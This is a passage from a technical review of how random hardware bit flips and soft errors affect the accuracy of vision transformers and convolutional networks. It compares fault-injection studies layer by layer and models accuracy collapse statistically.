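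Errors in different layers also do different amounts of harm, even when the layers have equal workloads. Liu and colleagues found that DeiT-base was least vulnerable from its third block to the middle of its eighth, a pattern they had not expected and could not fully explain. They counted each weight matrix as a separate layer, for a total of 50. In a campaign of 102,400 injections, no flip in 22 of these layers changed a prediction. *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* reports that the first layer is especially sensitive to flips in stored weights.

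Xue and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, which limits how precisely their results can rank the layers. In a network of 12 equal layers that has lost 10 points of accuracy, protecting one layer should regain about a point. An accuracy near 70%, measured on 10,000 pictures, has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.9 points from the choice of pictures alone. Reusing the same pictures in every run reduces this margin, but the new random flips in each run add variation. In CaiT-XXS-24, the expected gain is about half a point per layer. The ranking should be more reliable at the 30% loss, where the gains are about three times as large.

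Xue and colleagues had already met this limit in the Winograd study, where they protected a network in smaller and smaller segments and the savings levelled off at segments of about 1% of the operations. They suspected that fault injection could not measure the vulnerability factor of smaller segments precisely enough. Later work on transformers addresses measurement noise more explicitly. The study of stored weights repeated each experiment ten times and gave 95% confidence intervals, and Liu and colleagues chose their number of injections to keep the margin of error below 0.24 points at 99% confidence.

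### Feed-forward blocks and attention

Xue and colleagues also divided each transformer's operations into three groups: the matrix multiplications in the feed-forward blocks, those in attention, and the non-linear functions, softmax and GELU. The feed-forward blocks had the highest vulnerability factor. Attention had a much lower one, although it does a substantial share of the arithmetic. In the ResNets, the convolutions, which perform nearly all the computation, had by far the highest factor.

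The researchers attribute the first result to the number of operations in the feed-forward blocks, and the second mainly to the limit that softmax puts on errors. The operation counts support the first explanation. In ViT-B, the feed-forward matrices account for 63.5% of the operations and the attention matrices for 35.7%, so the feed-forward blocks take 1.8 times as many flips.

Softmax can confine only the errors that arise before it. In ViT-B, computing Q, K and the scores QKᵀ takes exactly half of attention's matrix arithmetic. The other half computes V, takes the weighted average and combines the heads' outputs. If softmax removed every error that arose before it, the feed-forward blocks would have 3.5 times as many flips that matter as attention.

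V is partly protected because each output token multiplies it by an attention weight, and with 197 tokens the average weight is about half a percent. A corrupted entry of V reaches all the output tokens, but most of them receive only a small fraction of the error, often too little to survive rounding to int8. The weighted average itself and the matrix that joins the heads lack this protection, and they make up 10% of the network's operations. If errors everywhere else in attention had no effect, the ratio would rise above six to one. The softmax explanation therefore roughly predicts attention's low factor, though the group's published account of this test describes the gap only as large.

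Experiments on language models suggest a different cause that would produce the same ranking. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested each matrix multiplication separately in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, two language models built from similar transformer layers. They used int8 inputs and 32-bit results, and flipped one of the highest bits of the results. Errors in the QKᵀ scores stayed confined, as the softmax explanation predicts. But the matrix that joins the attention heads and the last matrix of the feed-forward block were among the most sensitive parts of both models.

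Xie and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of these two matrices to normalisation. The matrices' results go into the running table of tokens, which the network normalises before the next step. A single very large error there distorts the token's whole row, whereas an error in another step affects only a few numbers. Consistent with this, the two matrices tolerated many small errors but not a few large ones, while the other parts tolerated both kinds.

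ViT-B also normalises its tokens after the joining matrix and the second feed-forward matrix. These do 7.9% and 31.8% of its arithmetic, so if only these two mattered, the feed-forward blocks would again outweigh attention by four to one. The 2023 test can't separate the two explanations, because it measured the joining matrix together with Q, K and V, and both feed-forward matrices together. Testing the first feed-forward matrix alone would be most useful, because softmax does not shield it and its results pass through GELU and another matrix before any normalisation. If protecting it regained little accuracy, that would support the normalisation explanation.

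Xie and colleagues convert the results that form K back to int8, which clips large errors, but keep the results of the joining matrix in floating point, which leaves large errors unclipped. Part of the difference between these steps may therefore come from the conversion, and the steps could rank differently in a vision transformer that converts different results.

The three groups leave out two small parts of a vision transformer, the patch embedding at the start and the matrix that computes the class scores at the end. Both can be unusually sensitive to a single error. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* that the patch embedding was the block most likely to cause a wrong classification on that low-power AI chip. Liu and colleagues found that flips in the final matrix were the most likely to change the prediction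 and caused about half of all changed predictions.

Liu and colleagues assign the final matrix 88% of the network's total vulnerability after weighting each layer by its number of multiply-add pairs. This weighting looks doubtful. It gives the patch embedding about 100 times the weight of a layer inside a block, but in a network with these dimensions the patch embedding performs only about a quarter as many multiply-adds as one feed-forward matrix. The final matrix performs less than 0.01% of ViT-B's operations, so random flips in arithmetic rarely strike it. It would therefore contribute very little to a vulnerability factor measured at a fixed bit error rate, however harmful each flip might be.

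### Softmax and GELU

Xue and colleagues found that protecting softmax and GELU regained some accuracy in the transformers, although these non-linear functions account for only about a quarter of a percent of the operations in ViT-B. If every flip did equal harm, protecting them would regain about a tenth of a point from a 30-point loss, too little to see on a chart. A visible gain therefore implies that a flip in either function does far more damage, on average, than a flip in a matrix multiplication. A gain of one point would mean about ten times as much damage.

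One reason is that softmax computes all 197 of a token's attention weights by dividing by the same total, so a flip in that total rescales every weight. If a flip turns a total of 40 into 8, each weight becomes five times too large and the weights sum to 5 instead of 1. Softmax normally keeps each weight between 0 and 1, which protects the network from errors in the scores, but this limit holds only if the chip computes softmax correctly.

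The number format may be another reason. Xie and colleagues note that int8 versions of transformers usually keep the non-linear functions in floating point for accuracy. If the 2023 injector did the same, a flip in the top exponent bit could produce a very large number inside softmax, whereas an int8 matrix multiplication would have clipped the error. The fragility would then come partly from the format, and an accelerator that computes these functions with integers might not share it.

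The ResNets show little of this effect, partly because of the method. The injector corrupts only multiplications and additions, and the ResNets' non-linear function, ReLU, needs neither. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so there is almost nothing in it for the injector to corrupt.

### Patch by patch

In the last test, Xue and colleagues examined whether flips matter more in some parts of the picture than in others. They calculated a vulnerability factor for each patch and drew the results as heat maps. The factors were fairly even across the picture in the transformers but highest at the centre in the ResNets.

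The researchers attribute the difference to how the networks combine information. A convolution covers only a small neighbourhood at a time, whereas self-attention combines information across all patches from the first layer onwards, so no region stays decisive for long. This explanation is plausible. The amount of arithmetic can't explain the difference, because ResNets also do the same work at every position within a layer, so the peak must reflect how much the central positions influence the answer. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and a convolutional network's windows overlap the centre of a picture more often than its edges.

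An even map could mean that all patches matter equally, or that the differences between them were too small to measure. Each of ViT-B's 197 tokens accounts for about half a percent of the arithmetic, so if the group protected one patch at a time, it should have regained only about 0.2 points of a 30-point loss, which is less than the uncertainty of an accuracy measured on 10,000 images.

### Tests the group did not make on transformers

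In convolutional networks, Xue and colleagues found that fault-free multiplications restored more accuracy than fault-free additions, but they did not repeat the comparison on the transformers. A matrix multiplication has almost exactly one addition for every multiplication, so any difference in a transformer would have to come from the size of the errors, not their number. The comparison would help chip designers because low voltage mainly corrupts the results of additions.

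Xue and colleagues did not check the injector on transformers either, although one of their earlier checks would be easy to repeat. They measured the typical size of the error in the output of VGG19's 11th layer. Operation-level and neuron-level injection gave nearly the same result for standard convolution, but operation-level injection gave a much smaller error for Winograd convolution. The same comparison on a single attention layer would cover matrix products in which both inputs change with every image, as in QKᵀ, and the division inside softmax, neither of which occurs in a convolution.

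The group ran the four transformers only in int8, although it had tested 16-bit versions of its convolutional networks. This injector has not been used to test whether the transformers keep their lead over the ResNets in a wider format or in floating point.

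## Why accuracy holds steady and then collapses

Xue and colleagues measured accuracy against the rate of flips per bit, but the flips that spoil a prediction are those that occur during the calculation for that image. The number of flips per image explains much of the shape of their curves.

### Expected flips per picture

If every exposed bit flips with the same probability, the average number of flips is that probability times the number of exposed bits:

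expected flips = bit error rate × operations per picture × bits per result

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, give ResNet18's workload as 1.8 billion FLOPs, by which they mean multiply-add pairs. *Swin Transformer* (2021) gives 4.5 billion for Swin-T, and Hugging Face's *Model card for swin_tiny_patch4_window7_224.ms_in22k* confirms that these are also pairs. OpenVINO's *swin-tiny-patch4-window7-224* lists 9.03 billion for the same design, presumably because it counts each multiplication and each addition separately. The injector flips bits in products and in sums, so here too each pair counts as two operations. With 16 bits per result, the flips per picture at the error rates where accuracy begins to fall are:

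ResNet18: 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 3.6 billion × 16 ≈ 17 flips

Swin-T: 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 9 billion × 16 ≈ 130 flips

The 16 bits are an assumption, because Xue and colleagues do not state the width of a result. The number of flips is proportional to that width. The number also depends on whether the rate applies to each bit or to each operation, and the group's papers define the rate both ways. In the transformer paper, the formula for the chance that a matrix multiplication contains an error includes only one chance of error per multiply-add pair.

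| What the error rate applies to | ResNet18 at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Swin-T at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of 32-bit results | 35 flips | 259 flips |
| Every bit of 16-bit products and 32-bit sums | 26 | 194 |
| Every bit of 16-bit results | 17 | 130 |
| Every bit of 8-bit results | 9 | 65 |
| Each operation once | 1.1 | 8.1 |
| Each multiply-add pair once | 0.5 | 4.1 |

The width changes the absolute numbers but not the comparison between the two networks, because the ratio between them is the same in every row. At a mean of 17 flips per picture, nearly every picture gets at least nine, and most predictions still survive. At a mean of 0.5, more than half of the pictures get none, so the plateau would be little evidence of how well the network tolerates a flip.

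### A model with fatal and harmless flips

The simplest model divides flips into fatal and harmless ones. Each flip spoils the prediction with probability q, independently of the others, and otherwise does nothing. If a picture takes λ flips on average, it takes qλ fatal ones on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability that it takes none as e^(−qλ). A spoiled prediction becomes a random guess, which is right once in 1,000 times on ImageNet. Accuracy is then:

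accuracy = chance level + (fault-free accuracy − chance level) × e^(−qλ)

This curve has no plateau. On an ordinary axis it falls fastest at the very start and then levels out towards chance. Researchers, however, plot the error rate on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies it by ten:

| Fatal flips expected per picture (qλ) | Predictions that survive |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% |
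| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

The first two steps together lower accuracy by less than ten points, and the last two make it collapse. Much of the apparent threshold therefore comes from the scale of the axis. A network can show a plateau and then a collapse even if every flip has the same small chance of doing harm.

Survival drops to 95% at 0.051 expected fatal flips and to 5% at 3.0, so the error rate rises by a factor of about 58 between the two points. This factor is the same for every network that fits the model. A larger q, or more bits per result, shifts the drop to lower error rates without changing the factor.

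The curve fixes only the product of q and λ, so uncertainty about the bits makes any estimate of q uncertain too. If "begins to fall" means that 5% of correct predictions are lost, and results have 16 bits, then q is about 1 in 340 for ResNet18 and 1 in 2,500 for Swin-T. The ResNet18 figure is plausible, since slightly under 1% of the single flips that Mahmoud and colleagues injected into int8 image classifiers changed the predicted category. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues measure q almost directly. They report a network's accuracy after one transient error, which in this model is the fault-free accuracy multiplied by 1 − q, apart from predictions that are correct by chance.

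In practice, the probability that a flip is fatal varies greatly between flips, because it depends on which bit flips and on the value being corrupted. *TreeFI* confirmed this with 65,536 injections per bit position in one layer of a small convolutional network. This variation does not change the shape of the curve. If only the top bit of an int8 value can be fatal, one flip in eight matters, but each of those is eight times as dangerous as the average flip, so qλ stays the same.

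A model in which each flip is either harmless or fatal is nearly exact for some floating-point networks. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes flips in the weights and intermediate values of language models that use BF16, a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as FP32. At a very low error rate, 10 of 100 trials fell to nearly the accuracy of random guessing because a few unlucky flips hit exponent bits. An average of about 0.1 fatal flips per trial would ruin about that many. A flipped weight stays wrong for a whole trial, so each trial was either nearly intact or ruined, and the average accuracy is not typical of either group.

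### How steep the fall is

Departures from the factor of 58 show how the flips cause damage. If it takes two or more damaging flips to make a prediction fail, accuracy holds steady for longer and then falls more steeply.

| Damaging flips needed to spoil a prediction | Error-rate factor between 95% and 5% survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 2.9 |

A collapse over a range of flip rates much narrower than a factor of 58 therefore suggests that many small errors add up. A wider range suggests that some images are more sensitive to flips than others. If half the images are ten times as sensitive as the other half, the sensitive ones start to fail at lower flip rates, and the range widens to a factor of about 240.

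Swin-T's accuracy seems to fall more steeply than it would if single flips caused the wrong predictions. It starts to drop at an error rate of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and is close to zero at 2 × 10⁻⁸, a rate 22 times higher. If 5% of the correct predictions were lost at the first rate, the single-flip model would leave 32% of them at the second, for an accuracy of about 26%. Leaving only 5% at the second rate would require losing 13% at the first, or about ten points of accuracy, which is a lot for the place where a curve starts to drop. Some accumulation of errors is the more likely explanation, though this inference rests on two points that the group described in words.

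In the BF16 version of ResNet50, single fatal flips could explain the whole curve. *RangeGuard* reports essentially unchanged accuracy up to a bit-flip rate of 10⁻⁹, and near-zero accuracy in most runs by 10⁻⁷. If 1% of runs fail at the first rate, the simple model predicts that 63% fail at the second. Int8 limits the size of each error, so it makes sense that int8 networks fail only after several errors.

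Both versions of the model assume that flips are independent. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), a study of bit flips in stored parameters, calls this a first-order abstraction that suits isolated upsets in memory. Some faults flip many bits together, such as a failed word line, which serves a whole row of memory cells, or a particle strike that upsets several cells. At the same bit error rate, flips in clusters of ten affect one tenth as many pictures as independent flips. The plateau then extends to bit error rates up to ten times higher if a cluster does no more harm than a single flip, but this gain disappears if the ten errors reinforce one another.

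### The statistical model of Huang and colleagues

In *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues start from the accumulation of errors. They treat the errors at a network's output as random noise, then calculate how large the noise is and how often it raises a wrong category's score above the right one's.

The analysis assumes that weights, neuron values and errors all follow normal distributions centred on zero. The justification is the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent random terms is approximately normal, since each neuron computes such a sum. The analysis also assumes that the values within a layer are independent and identically distributed, and it ignores the activation function. To check the first assumption, single bits were flipped in the input of the second convolution layer of LeNet, a small network, and the error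 was recorded in one neuron of each layer from there on. The errors fitted a normal curve in every layer except the one where the flip occurred, because the error had not yet spread there.

If a neuron adds up m products of inputs and weights, these assumptions give:

variance of the output = m × variance of the inputs × variance of the weights

variance of the output error = m × variance of the input errors × variance of the weights

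The variances of the error and the signal grow by the same factor, so the ratio of error to signal stays the same from layer to layer. This ratio, the model's central quantity, is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the correct values (RRMSE, or "relative error").

The size of the initial error follows from the number format. If a layer's values run from −bound to +bound, flipping the top bit changes a value by the bound, flipping the next bit changes it by half the bound, and so on. The root-mean-square change over all bit positions is:

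int8: bound / √6

int16: bound / √12

In int8, the top bit contributes three quarters of the mean squared change, although it receives one flip in eight. The formulas do not apply to floating point, where the size of the change depends on the value and a few enormous errors keep the combined error from following a normal distribution.

In a convolution layer with ic input channels, oc output channels, K × K filters and H × H feature maps, one flipped weight causes a root-mean-square output error of σ / (K√(ic × oc)), where σ is the change given by the format formula. One flipped input causes an error of σ / (H√ic). With 3 × 3 filters, 64 output channels and a 224 × 224 map, the flipped weight causes about nine times as much error, because the layer uses it at every position in the image.

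Independent errors add in squares:

total relative error² = sum of the squared relative errors from every layer

Squared error therefore grows in proportion to the number of flips, and relative error grows with its square root.

### From relative error to accuracy

The last step compares the noisy scores. For a network with C categories and relative error E, Huang and colleagues derive:

accuracy = ∫ φ(x) × Φ(x + 1/E)^(C−1) dx

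Here x is the random error in the right category's score, φ is the density of the normal distribution, and Φ(x + 1/E) is the probability that one rival stays below the right category. Raising this to the power C − 1 gives the probability that all the rivals stay below. The formula assumes that without faults the right category's score leads every rival by the same margin, one standard deviation of the scores. The separate formula for two categories assumes a lead of two standard deviations, so the formulas disagree when C = 2.

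With 1,000 categories, the integral gives 95% accuracy at a relative error of 0.20, 50% at 0.31 and 5% at 0.66. The number of flips grows with the square of the relative error, so accuracy falls from 95% to 5% as the flip rate rises by a factor of about 11. If single fatal flips caused the loss, the same fall would take a factor of 58. The next table scales both curves to reach 50% survival at the same flip rate.

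| Error rate (1 = half of predictions survive) | Survival, single fatal flips | Survival, accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 18% |
| 4 | 6% | 6% |

The two curves differ mainly before the collapse. Noise smaller than the gap between the top two class scores barely reduces accuracy, so accumulation produces a plateau that would also be visible on a linear axis. If the reading above is right, Swin-T's factor of 22 lies between the two models.

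Huang and colleagues tested the formula on int8 networks at 31 different bit error rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. When they ran a single picture 10,000 times at each rate, the formula came close to the measured accuracy of VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18. With 10,000 different pictures, it deviated from the measured accuracy, which they attribute to differences between pictures that the formula leaves out. The correct class leads by a different margin in each picture, so pictures fail at different error rates and average accuracy falls more gradually.

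For practical use they replace the integral with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1/C + (fault-free accuracy − 1/C) × (1 + e^(−ms)) / (1 + e^(s(E − m)))

The constant m sets the relative error at which the fall in accuracy is centred, and s sets its steepness. The paper prints a plus sign in the first bracket, but only a minus sign gives the fault-free accuracy when E is zero. When fitted to four measured points, this curve matched both tests much better. It describes the collapse but does not explain it, because m and s come from the measurements.

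### Predictions and checks

Huang and colleagues tested the rule for adding errors by injecting flips into random combinations of layers, 32 in all, and the relative error they measured agreed well with the sum of squares. The prediction that depth does not matter held approximately. When they injected flips at a rate of 10⁻⁶ in various layers, the relative error varied within a small range as it passed through the network. They attribute the variation to the non-linear functions, which filter out some errors. When they tested MRFI on VGG11, the size of the error also stayed fairly stable from layer to layer.

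The model also predicts that relative error rises in proportion to the bound, and the simulations confirmed this. Fault-free accuracy hardly changes over a wide range of bounds, so an engineer can make an integer network more resilient by choosing the smallest bound that still fits the data. By the formula, a network with 10 categories tolerates about twice the error rate of one with 1,000 before accuracy on a picture drops to 95%, so results on CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and ImageNet (1,000) are not directly comparable.

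An int16 value has twice as many bits that can flip as an int8 value, but the typical flip has half the squared effect, so the two formats should be equally vulnerable at the same bit error rate. They were in the simulations, which used the same bound for both. But in the group's Winograd experiments (Xue and colleagues), the int16 networks were more vulnerable. Wider bounds in the int16 versions would explain this, for instance if both formats used the same step between neighbouring values. This is a guess, because the Winograd paper does not give the bounds.

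Huang and colleagues built the model partly to save computing time. Finding the five most fragile layers of a 153-layer network by trying every combination would take about 420 years at 50 images per second. Relative error settles after far fewer images than accuracy does, and because squared errors add, one measurement per layer is enough to calculate the error for every combination. In VGGNet-11, eight measurements with 1,000 images each replaced 56 experiments with 10,000 each, and the three layers they picked were the best of all 56 choices. They also injected flips only into the top bit, since one such flip in int16 adds as much squared error as 12 random ones. They estimate a 128-fold reduction in computing time for a complete accuracy curve. They call the loss of precision negligible but support this with charts rather than an error figure.

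### Whether the model fits transformers

Huang and colleagues did not test a transformer, and several of their assumptions fit one poorly. Softmax attention weights are all positive, so they are not centred on zero. Layer normalisation lets one huge error disturb a token's whole row, whereas they assume an error passes through without disturbing the signal. They also flip bits only in finished neurons and weights, where the bound limits the change, and not in running totals.

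Experiments on language models also provide evidence against a constant relative error. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes experiments that injected computation faults into one transformer block at a time. Accuracy stayed stable when the faults were in early or middle blocks and dropped when they were in the last three or four. On the ARC question set, the model Phi scored between 81.26 and 82.21 with faults in any of its first 29 blocks and between 80.16 and 80.39 with faults in any of the last three. The gap is only about one to two points, but a constant relative error would produce no gap if the blocks took equal numbers of flips. Later blocks apparently remove part of an error that arises early, while an error near the end passes through too few blocks for much of it to be removed. Liu and colleagues also found differences between layers in DeiT-base, which is further evidence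 against a constant relative error, although the pattern was different.

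## Flips in stored weights and intermediate values

Several later groups flipped bits in stored numbers instead of in the arithmetic, either in the learned weights or in the values that one layer passes to the next. A network stores far fewer bits than it computes, so at the same bit error rate, far fewer flips occur in its weights than in its arithmetic. Each weight flip can do more damage, though, because the network uses the wrong weight for every token of every image.

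### Int8 weights in seven vision transformers

For *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors*, a group at Xidian University tested seven versions of the original vision transformer on ImageNet, including Base, Large and Huge models with patches 14 to 32 pixels wide. The group converted the trained weights from FP32 to int8, flipped random bits in the integers, converted the weights back to FP32 and ran the network. A flip therefore changed a weight by at most half of its int8 range. The rest of the calculation stayed in floating point, so nothing clipped a layer's outputs.

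The group tested error rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², which correspond to between seven and about seven million flips in a Base model. The highest rate is enough to damage one weight in 13. The group ran each setting ten times, with new random positions each time.

The group summarised each curve by its thresholds, the highest flip rates at which classification error rose by no more than 0, 1, 5 or 10 percentage points. They suggest the 1-point threshold for safety-critical uses and the 5-point threshold for less critical ones, and regard predictions beyond the 10-point threshold as unreliable without protection. Thresholds differed between models by up to several orders of magnitude. Larger models with smaller patches generally tolerated higher flip rates, even though a larger model has more flips at any given rate.

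The zero-loss threshold is the least dependable of the four. The curve can be nearly flat over a wide range of rates, and there a chance difference of a tenth of a point between runs can change whether a rate counts as harmless. The 5-point and 10-point thresholds fall where the curve is steep, so the same difference hardly moves them.

The ten runs at each setting agreed closely. The widest error bar on the whole-model curves was 0.0044, less than half a percentage point. The narrow bars are consistent with the accumulation of many small errors, which the limited range of int8 makes likely. If a few severe flips had caused the loss, accuracy would have collapsed in some runs and stayed intact in others, and the bars would have been much wider.

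### Which int8 weights matter most

To find the sensitive layers, the Xidian group flipped bits in one layer at a time at a fixed error rate. They measured each layer's vulnerability factor, which is the accuracy lost when only that layer is faulty. It averaged 5.4 and 4.3 per layer in the two Base models they tested this way. The Large models have 24 layers instead of 12, and their vulnerability factors were much lower except in the first two layers. The Huge model was also most sensitive in its early layers.

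The group then removed each layer in turn, replacing it with a step that passes its input on unchanged. Accuracy fell most when they removed the first layer or the layers around the eighth and ninth. This roughly matched the pattern from the bit flips, so a layer's sensitivity to flips seems to depend largely on how much that layer contributes to the network's accuracy.

Within the first layer, the matrix that joins the attention heads was the most sensitive part, despite its small size. In a Base model it has about 590,000 weights, a quarter as many as either feed-forward matrix, so at a fixed error rate it receives about a quarter as many flips. In the fourth to ninth layers of the Base model with 16-pixel patches, the two feed-forward matrices contributed most.

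In the first layers of the Base models, the weights that produce V were more sensitive than those that produce Q and K. This supports Xue and colleagues' explanation that softmax makes attention less vulnerable, because softmax does not limit errors in V. The Large models showed no such peak in sensitivity.

The group also compared individual attention heads and found clear differences in sensitivity, mostly in the first layer. The three most sensitive heads in each layer included some that attend to distant patches and some that attend to nearby ones, so the distance a head covers is a poor guide to which heads need protection.

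### Sampling single flips in FP32 weights

Bhaduri and colleagues asked a narrower question: if one random bit in an FP32 weight flips, how likely is the network to fail? Their smaller network, ViT-Tiny, has 5.5 million weights and 177 million weight bits. Testing every bit at ten seconds each would take 56 years, so they tested a random sample and calculated how large it had to be:

n = N t² p(1 − p) / (e²(N − 1) + t² p(1 − p))

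Here n is the number of flips to test, N is the number of possible faults, p is a prior guess at the failure rate, and e is the acceptable margin of error. The constant t depends on the desired confidence and is 2.576 for 99%. The product p(1 − p) measures how much the outcomes vary and is largest at p = 0.5, so a researcher who knows nothing about the failure rate starts with that value.

For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, the formula gives 16,538 flips for ViT-Tiny. An infinitely large network would need 16,589, so network size hardly matters. A better estimate of the failure rate makes much more difference. Once the first campaign had shown a rate near 3%, about 280 flips per layer were enough for a margin of two points at 95% confidence.

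After each flip, the researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 satellite images from EuroSAT, a ten-category dataset, and then restored the weight. The fault-free network classified 97.9% of the test images correctly.

| Outcome of one flip in ViT-Tiny | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of accuracy | 15,819 | 95.65% |
| Minor loss | 234 | 1.41% |
| Significant loss, accuracy still at least 50% | 20 | 0.12% |
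| Accuracy between 20% and 50% | 15 | 0.09% |
| Accuracy below 20% | 352 | 2.13% |
| Infinite or invalid numbers | 98 | 0.59% |

The last four rows, counted as failures, total 485 flips, or 2.93% (±0.34 points) of all flips. Of these failures, 92.8% were catastrophic, meaning that the network produced invalid numbers or nearly random answers. ViT-Small, which has four times as many weights and sorts photographs into 100 categories, failed after 3.18% of flips, and 95.3% of its failures were catastrophic. The two networks' overall failure rates are too close to tell apart statistically. The group injected about 51,000 flips in about 80 hours.

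Both rates are close to 1 in 32, the chance that a random flip hits the top exponent bit. That bit caused about 96% of the failures. Among the other exponent bits of ViT-Small, bit 26 was the most harmful, at 3.1%, even though bits 27 to 29 are higher. The way FP32 stores small numbers may explain this. In a weight of 0.002, bits 27 to 29 are already 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight to almost nothing. Bit 26 is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 256.

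No mantissa flip caused a failure in either network, but the evidence is stronger for ViT-Small than for ViT-Tiny. When n trials produce no failure, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is 0.07% for ViT-Small, which had 4,600 mantissa trials, and 2.6% for ViT-Tiny, which had only 115. The ViT-Tiny limit is almost as high as the overall rate.

The way the group picked its flips may have skewed the overall figure. Each trial chose one of the network's tensors, the separate tables in which the software keeps its weights, and then a number inside it. Every tensor was equally likely to be chosen, whatever its size, but the formula assumes that every weight was. The standard software version of ViT-Tiny has 152 tensors, and 100 of them hold only normalisation settings or biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. These 100 tensors contain about half a percent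 of the weights but would have received two thirds of the flips. The distortion is probably modest, because a flip in the top exponent bit is usually fatal wherever it lands, but the true rate for a random weight bit could lie outside the stated margin.

### Layers and components in FP32

The layer-by-layer results of Bhaduri and colleagues differ from those of the Xidian group. In ViT-Tiny, the first transformer block was one of the least vulnerable, with a failure rate of 1.8%, and the third to sixth blocks were the most vulnerable, at 3.6% to 4.3%. However, each block had only about 280 trials, so the difference is between five failures and at most twelve, and the confidence intervals overlap. In FP32, a flip in the top exponent bit does so much damage that the layer's importance to the network matters little. An int8 flip does less damage, so differences between layers are easier to see.

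The final normalisation layer, just before the class scores, stood out because 11.1% of flips there caused a failure. If only the top exponent bit were fatal, the rate could not exceed 3.1%, so three or four of the 32 bit positions must be dangerous in this layer. The researchers point out that its weights rescale every token and that no later layer can correct the error. But the layer holds only 384 of the model's 5.5 million weights, so random flips would almost never hit it.

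Inside the blocks, the second feed-forward matrix was more fragile than the first. In the third block, 6.7% of flips in the second matrix caused failure (about eleven failures), against 1.8% in the first (about three). Such small counts would prove little alone, but the researchers found similar differences in two other blocks. The result also fits Xie and colleagues' explanation for language models, that a matrix is sensitive when its results go straight into the running table of tokens. Errors from the first matrix must pass through GELU and the second matrix before they reach that table.

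Bhaduri and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity of the Q, K and V weights to softmax, which they believe limits errors from all three. The Xidian results make this explanation doubtful for V, at least in the first layers of Base models.

### From one flip to an error rate

If each flip independently has a 2.93% chance of causing failure, the share of trials with no failure after k flips is 0.9707^k, which falls to one half at about 23 flips. In ViT-Tiny's 177 million weight bits, 23 flips correspond to a bit error rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, half of the trials would be close to full accuracy and half close to random guessing.

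The same calculation for ViT-Small gives 21 flips among 695 million bits, an error rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. The larger network tolerates about the same number of flips but reaches that number at a quarter of the error rate.

A rough independent check comes from *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026). The researchers flipped random bits in the FP32 weights of ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny, which have 181.7 million bits each, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. They repeated each setting 400 to 1,000 times, until the average accuracy settled to within 1%. Without protection, accuracy dropped drastically at flip rates as low as 10⁻⁸, which they equate with fewer than six flips.

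At a rate of 10⁻⁸, their networks take 1.8 flips on average. The estimate from single flips then predicts that about one trial in 20 fails, which would lower average accuracy by roughly four points. The two results agree on where the decline begins but may differ on how steep it is there. Random flips of the top exponent bit cannot explain a larger drop, because fewer than 6% of trials would have one. Either flips in other bits reduce accuracy more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, than on EuroSAT, which has ten, or "drastically" describes the curve at rates above 10⁻⁸.

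Ahmadilivani and colleagues also tested FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format, and found it slightly more resilient than FP32. An FP16 weight has half as many bits as an FP32 weight, but each has one top exponent bit, so both formats have the same number of flips in that position at the same bit error rate. A flip there changes a number less in FP16, by a factor of 65,536 instead of 2¹²⁸.

### Leaving out the most dangerous bit

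Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*, also flipped bits in FP32 weights, but excluded the top exponent bit to avoid infinite and invalid numbers. They tested ViT, DeiT and Swin in tiny, small and base sizes on CIFAR-10, at flip rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹.

Excluding the top exponent bit shifts the curves a lot. In the ViT-Tiny experiments of Bhaduri and colleagues, flips in the other seven exponent bits caused failure in 8 of 1,421 trials, and flips in the mantissa and sign bits never did. If flips in the top exponent bit are left out, about 1 in 800 random flips would cause failure instead of 1 in 34, so the same network would appear to tolerate more than 20 times the error rate. On this estimate, 5% of trials would fail at an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Baradaran and colleagues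 found that the accuracy of unprotected DeiT-Tiny, a network of the same size, varied considerably between runs at 2 × 10⁻⁷. This gives the estimate some support, although it rests on only eight failures.

Even without flips in the top exponent bit, accuracy fell abruptly, which the researchers attribute to changes in one or a few of the remaining exponent bits. Swin's accuracy fell more abruptly than that of ViT and DeiT, and they suggest its architecture may be the reason. Model size could also explain the difference, since Swin-Tiny has about 29 million weights, five times as many as ViT-Tiny, and so gets five times as many flips at the same rate. Comparing Swin-Base with ViT-Base would test the effect of architecture better because they are similar in size, with 88 million and 86 million weights.

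Baradaran and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable, whereas the Xidian group found the opposite. The difference in number formats may explain this. A single flip can ruin an FP32 network, and a larger network has more bits that can flip, so it is more likely to fail. In int8, each error is limited in size, and a larger network's greater tolerance for small errors may outweigh the extra errors in its additional weights. The Xidian group also compared a different range of model sizes and varied the patch size, which may explain part of the difference.

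### What a sweep of error rates can establish

Bhaduri and colleagues argue that the usual method, sweeping through error rates with a fixed number of repeats, shows how accuracy declines as faults multiply but gives no confidence bound on the probability that a single random flip causes failure. That probability matters most for radiation, which usually causes one flip at a time.

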